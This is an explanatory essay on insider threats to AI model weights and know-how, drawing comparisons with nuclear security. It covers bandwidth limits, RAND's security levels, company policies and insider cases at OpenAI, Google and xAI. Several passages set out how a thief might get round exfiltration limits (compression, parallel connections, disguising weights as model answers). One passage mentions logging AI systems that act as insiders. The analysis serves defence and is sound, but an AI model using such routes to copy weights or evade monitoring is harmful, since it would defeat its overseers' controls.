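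Slow copying is also easier to detect than slow theft of uranium. Suppose a site normally sends out 100 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes, and a thief adds 1 megabit a second, or 10.8 gigabytes a day. A daily test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect this on about 28 percent of days. A test on the 30-day total would almost certainly detect it, because the thief would have added 324 gigabytes to a total whose standard deviation is only about 55 gigabytes (10 × √30). By then the thief would have copied 16 percent of the file.

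A thief can sell any amount of stolen uranium, but someone who has copied only 16 percent of a model's weights usually has nothing that works. The company therefore has until the last day of copying to catch the thief, if it knows what normal traffic looks like. If its traffic were growing by 10 percent a month, a month's growth would look much like the theft.

### How tight the limit can be

A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the company's ordinary business. RAND points out that commercial models are hard to isolate because customers need constant online access to them. A text service that sends out a billion words a day, at about 6 bytes a word, needs only 6 gigabytes, which fits within 1 megabit a second. A video service that sends out 100,000 clips a day, at 20 megabytes each, needs 2 terabytes, as much as the weights themselves.

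A company could deal with this by keeping the weights on computers with a very tight limit on outgoing data and letting other computers handle larger files, though that is harder if the model produces the video. The company could also check the type of traffic as well as its volume, and allow the computers that run the model to send out only answers to customers. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as answers.

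The limit should apply to all outgoing traffic combined. If each of ten connections may carry 1 megabit a second, a thief who uses all of them needs 18.5 days instead of 185. Even with a combined limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, needs 46 days.

### What the limit misses

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from taking data out on a physical drive. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a person can carry it out in minutes. To guard against this, the company needs the older measures of exit searches, locked equipment, and a second person in the room. The National Security Agency's difficulties with unlocked server racks show that these measures can be hard to maintain.

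Counting can keep track of drives, but not of the data on them. Data centres regularly replace failed drives, so one leaving the building can look routine. A company can guard against theft by numbering each drive and having witnesses watch staff destroy the old ones. But the count will not change if an insider brings in a personal drive, copies the weights onto it and takes it home.

The bandwidth limit also depends on the people who set it. An administrator who can raise it from 1 megabit to 10 gigabits a second would need only half an hour to copy the weights. A company can require two people to approve any change and automatically alert a team that the administrator does not belong to. A connection that physically cannot carry more data is stronger, because the insider would have to change equipment in a room where others might notice.

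Every copy of the weights needs the same protection. If four data centres strictly limit how fast data can leave and a fifth does not, a thief will use the fifth. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers' own computers, including laptops, still sometimes held weights. An employee can walk out with a laptop, so limiting the network's speed does not protect those copies.

Insiders can do two kinds of harm without a large data transfer. They might take the ideas behind a model, which can fit into a few lines of code, or misuse the model inside the company, where staff tools may have fewer restrictions than the public product.

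### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses the scale in RAND's 2024 report. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways someone might steal weights. They generally included a method if they knew attackers had already used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest state agencies. Each of the scale's five security levels describes what a company would need to defend against one of those classes.

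| Level | Whom the protection should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Insiders become a main concern at level 3. At that level, RAND wants staff to use the weights only through interfaces that resist copying. More generally, it recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running a programme to detect insider threats. Its measures for the highest level include physical limits on outgoing data and completely isolated networks for work that needs direct access to the weights.

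The scale fits insiders imperfectly because it ranks attackers by their resources, and insiders get access, authority and knowledge from their jobs. An engineer acting alone and an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service may have the same password, but the second has expert help and may be acting under threats to their family. A company that reaches level 3 might stop the first but not the second. The insider measures also rest on less expertise than the rest of the report, since only two of the 32 people interviewed specialized in insider threats.

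### What the companies promise

Nuclear operators design against a threat that the state describes, while AI companies largely choose which threats to design against. Anthropic has published its choice in some detail. It calls its stronger set of protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of these protections, with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

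Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed what they were supposed to achieve. Its policy had excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from their scope, but a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

The February 2026 risk report keeps these exclusions. It defines a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, Anthropic's planning would cover a talented hacker in the finance department but not an ordinary engineer who can request access. Most known nuclear insiders used the access that came with their jobs, and Anthropic excludes the equivalent group from the threats it plans for.

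Although the standard excludes these people, two-party approval and limits on outgoing data would still hinder an engineer. Anthropic does not claim that its measures are enough, and says that defending against such insiders would take investments beyond what it has achieved. Admitting this is more candid than making a promise it could not keep. But Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would otherwise have strengthened its defences.

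Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the definition does not say whether those companies' employees count as insiders. Under the IAEA's definition, any employee with authorized access would.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, describes a longer-term plan to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. AI systems with staff-like permissions count as insiders under this plan, so the logs would cover them too.

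The same policy recommends that, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, the whole industry be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This goes further than many nuclear rules, but it is a recommendation, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Anthropic's summaries of the three later revisions, the last in May 2026, mention no change on insiders. The company's August risk report did change its appendix on weight security. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes that change and attributes the changes throughout the report mainly to the growing hacking ability of AI models.

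OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published measures relevant to insiders. In June 2024 OpenAI described research systems that restricted outgoing traffic and required more than one person to approve access to stored weights. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale and recommended about level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Neither document specifies which insiders the company expects to stop, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's exclusions, and the absence of stated exclusions does not necessarily mean better protection.

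### Outside checks and the September accord

Few outsiders have publicly assessed these defences. Thiergart, who helps lead a group of about 40 people from across the industry working towards level 5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. A few might have started on level 4, and some were much further behind. Thiergart, who wants the companies to spend more on security, based this personal judgement on talking to them, and it is 18 months old.

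Anthropic has given outsiders a larger role since April 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This resembles the checks on nuclear managers that a superior cannot remove, because the executives under review do not make the final decision on who reviews them.

Two documents that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 add little on insiders. One is an executive order that concerns only terminology. It replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and "Super Intelligence" is now the preferred term in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

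The other is a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. This structure would be well suited to guarding against insiders, since it gives people outside the chain of command the power to inspect and report. But the controls the article describes concern what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems. A company could apparently satisfy all four layers without checking whether an engineer could copy the weights. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

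An earlier order told officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies could let the government use new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists protections against insider risk among the conditions. Each partner adds people who might misuse the model, so these protections are necessary, though access to a model need not include its weights. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the administration's AI framework was still unpublished on 13 October, so the public could not judge how strict any such protections were.

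### What protection costs and how long it matters

Thiergart wants much stronger protection but argues that the extreme compartmentalization typical of American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government security clearances also take too long for the industry, and a large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. Few engineers would agree to move to a remote site beside a data centre.

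The amount of work lost to security rules depends heavily on how many people they affect. If 1,000 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day to approvals, the company loses the work of about 42 full-time staff. If the rules affect only the 50 who need direct access to weights, it loses the work of about two. Better tools reduce the loss further, because researchers who can do their jobs through a safe interface have no reason to ask for the files. Limiting which ideas each researcher can see slows work more, since researchers make progress partly by learning what their colleagues have tried.

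The benefit of stealing weights may also be short-lived. The best models with published weights are only months behind the best private ones, so a thief may gain no more than a head start. If anyone will be able to download an equally capable model in six months, a thief who copies the private model on its first day gains six months, but one who needs 185 days because of a limit of 1 megabit a second gains nothing. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, will still be usable in a bomb decades later.

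This argument supports strong protection for the newest models and much less for old ones, but it does not show that the head start is harmless. If a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, six months without safeguards could matter a great deal, and the company would have had less time to adapt its other defences. The gap could also widen if companies keep their strongest models private or others stop publishing weights.

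Thiergart gives sabotage as another reason to protect the systems even if rivals catch up. When two countries are level, each has more to gain from damaging the other's models, and an insider who alters weights doesn't need to take anything out. A form of accounting works again here, because a company can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the finished file and check the file against it later. Changing even one number will change the fingerprint. The check won't detect tampering with the training data or the model that happened before the company took the first fingerprint.

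## Insider cases and the theft of know-how at AI companies

An AI company can fingerprint its model weights, limit how fast they leave its systems and number the drives that hold them, but these measures do little to protect the know-how behind the model, which an engineer can explain in conversation. RAND calls this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques, methods and design ideas that make AI systems better or cheaper. The best-documented insider cases at AI companies have involved know-how and confidential plans, and nobody has shown that the insiders took weights.

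### Why know-how is hard to guard

A company can keep its model weights on a small number of computers, but its know-how is spread across source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list four properties that affect how hard an idea is to protect: its complexity, how many staff need it, where it is stored, and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. They see no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

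Limiting outgoing data can delay the theft of model weights for months, but it hardly slows the theft of ideas. The sizes below are round numbers for illustration.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| 2,000 pages of text | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds |
| An hour of compressed speech | 7.2 megabytes | 58 seconds |
| Thirty lines of code | 2 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds |

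A stolen training method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs computers, data and engineers to apply it. But the method may also improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power to match its rivals (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). The advantage of a secret method lasts until somebody else has the same idea, which may take weeks or years.

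### RAND's five levels for know-how

The RAND researchers list 44 ways to obtain a company's insights and describe five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. These levels build on the ones RAND proposed for model weights in 2024. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good security. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme to detect insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works by requiring isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures could require government support and years of preparation.

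Their main principle is compartmentalization, so that fewer places hold a complete insight and fewer people know it. Suppose 20 people know a training method, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of letting it slip. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 18 percent.

The company could instead split the method into five parts and tell each part to a different group of 20. Somebody would still leak a part in 63 percent of years, but all five would leak in the same year only about 0.02 percent of the time. This helps only if each part is worth little by itself, and somebody still has to know how the parts fit together.

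Protection is weakest where it depends on people. Twenty experts consulted for a study rated attacks that exploit staff and poor procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. A talkative employee may reveal as much to an amateur as to a spy. Many such leaks are unintentional, such as a careless remark at a conference, so a programme that looks for malicious staff will miss them. The ratings are opinions, mostly from a workshop in May 2025, not a count of actual thefts.

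### A recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the US government charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had put it there around 28 September. According to the complaint, Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or take part in meetings there.

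A team that looks for hidden recorders found the device when it swept the room, as Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. The room had no camera when the device was put there, but cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near it on 10 days in September, according to Gioino (2026) in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. By 5 October the room had a camera, which recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, and the FBI arrested him the same day.

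Forlini treats the 5 October visit as a continuing breakdown in security because OpenAI had already found the device. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI was coordinating the timing of the dismissal with the FBI, and the visit produced some of the strongest public evidence in the case. At Doel, the saboteur had no need to return to the scene, and investigators never identified anyone.

The complaint also says that about six weeks before the device was installed, Alfozan asked an internal AI tool which rooms OpenAI used for important meetings. A reviewer who saw those questions alongside the camera footage might have become suspicious, though many honest employees ask where meetings take place. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the questions had raised an alert.

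It is unclear how much information left the company. Investigators could not recover any files from the device's memory card, but in November prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September on Alfozan's personal computer, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). The sweep found the device within two days, but if the prosecutors are right, the recording had gone on for weeks. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had wrongly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

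Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The defence later said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. They have pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage.

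Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

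### Linwei Ding and Google

The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is better established because a jury has decided it. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with four counts of trade secret theft, then expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15.

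Ding wrote software for Google's data centres and could read confidential documents as part of the job. From May 2022 to the spring of 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could not be secret because thousands of employees had access to them. The jury rejected this argument, but the wide access did make the theft easier.

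Google had several chances to discover the theft but at first accepted an innocent explanation, like the nuclear staff who took tampering for a mistake. In December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files and asked him about them. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. That month a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. At the end of December Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. Google searched its logs only then, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after they had begun.

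### A dispute at xAI

The third case is a civil dispute. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. xAI said it had found the copying in its security logs. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's trade secrets.

A judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file an amended version. In March she refused to pause the case for six months while xAI looked for more evidence, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The dispute shows how hard it is to tell theft from an ordinary job change. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so engineers may take their skills to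 a rival, though they may not take their employer's secrets.

| | OpenAI (alleged) | Google (jury verdict) | xAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage used | Access to the building, and knowledge of its meeting rooms | Access to documents that came with the job | Access to files that came with the job |
| What caught it | A search for hidden recorders | A query about one upload, then news of Ding's company and a search of the logs | Security logs |
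| How late | Two days for the device, perhaps weeks for the recordings | About 19 months | Weeks |
| Weights taken | No indication, according to OpenAI | None among the trade secrets in the case | Not part of the main public allegations |

None of the three is known to have used authority over other people. If the allegations are true, in every case information had left the company before anybody noticed. The table cannot show how many insiders the companies have missed.

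### What nuclear operators have that AI companies lack

Nuclear operators have more legal power than AI companies to check their staff. Before people may enter an American power plant unescorted, the operator must have the FBI check their fingerprints against criminal records and must arrange a psychological assessment. Federal rules also require random drug and alcohol tests and observation of behaviour at work. An AI company can search its own offices and laptops and buy commercial background checks, but it has no comparable access to FBI records. A 1988 federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, with an exception for some firms that guard nuclear plants. Neither kind of employer can search a home computer, where prosecutors say they found the OpenAI recordings.

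AI companies also have no regulator to define the threat they must protect against. RAND's researchers describe what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but leave companies to decide which insights and attackers matter. A design basis threat would specify the attackers, and an inspector could then judge a company's protection against them.

Nuclear workers are also used to searches, escorts and restricted areas, whereas many AI researchers come from universities, where people build careers by publishing and discussing their work. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because people at nuclear sites have propped doors open and failed to report colleagues. But an AI company that introduced nuclear-style security rules would be changing the terms of a job that people had already accepted.

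### Would nuclear-style controls do more harm than good?

The main objection to strict controls is that they would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over insights than over weights, because protecting insights that exist in conversations and documents means restricting everyone's daily work. The best response is to protect only a few insights strictly, chosen for their value and how long rivals would take to find them. The lower levels of RAND's scale impose little burden, and the researchers think level 3 is achievable within an ordinary company structure.

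Controls that drive staff away could increase leaks. Suppose that of 300 people who know a method, an average of three a year disclose it to a rival. Strict rules halve that to 1.5, but also push six more people a year into jobs with competitors, where half of them use the method. Total disclosures rise from 3 to 4.5. This calculation treats every disclosure as equally harmful, but a company mainly worried about a hostile government might accept more leaks to local rivals in exchange for fewer to foreign spies.

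Controls on information, such as rules against sharing documents, could also be used to silence staff who worry about safety. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned in a memo that the company's security was too weak to protect its key ideas from foreign spies. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and said it had not dismissed him for raising security concerns. Aschenbrenner said the document in question was about safety and security, and that he had shared it with three outside researchers for comment.

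The nuclear industry offers a partial answer, because it protects secrets without requiring workers to stay silent about safety. Federal law protects nuclear workers who report safety concerns, and they can report directly to the NRC, which has staff cleared to see secret material. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives some employees of large developers similar protection when they report catastrophic risks to the state. Legal protection does not always prevent retaliation. In 1996 the NRC ordered independent oversight of how the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut handled its employees' safety concerns. An AI company could go further by requiring someone outside management to approve any search of an employee's messages, so that executives could not use a leak inquiry to find a critic.
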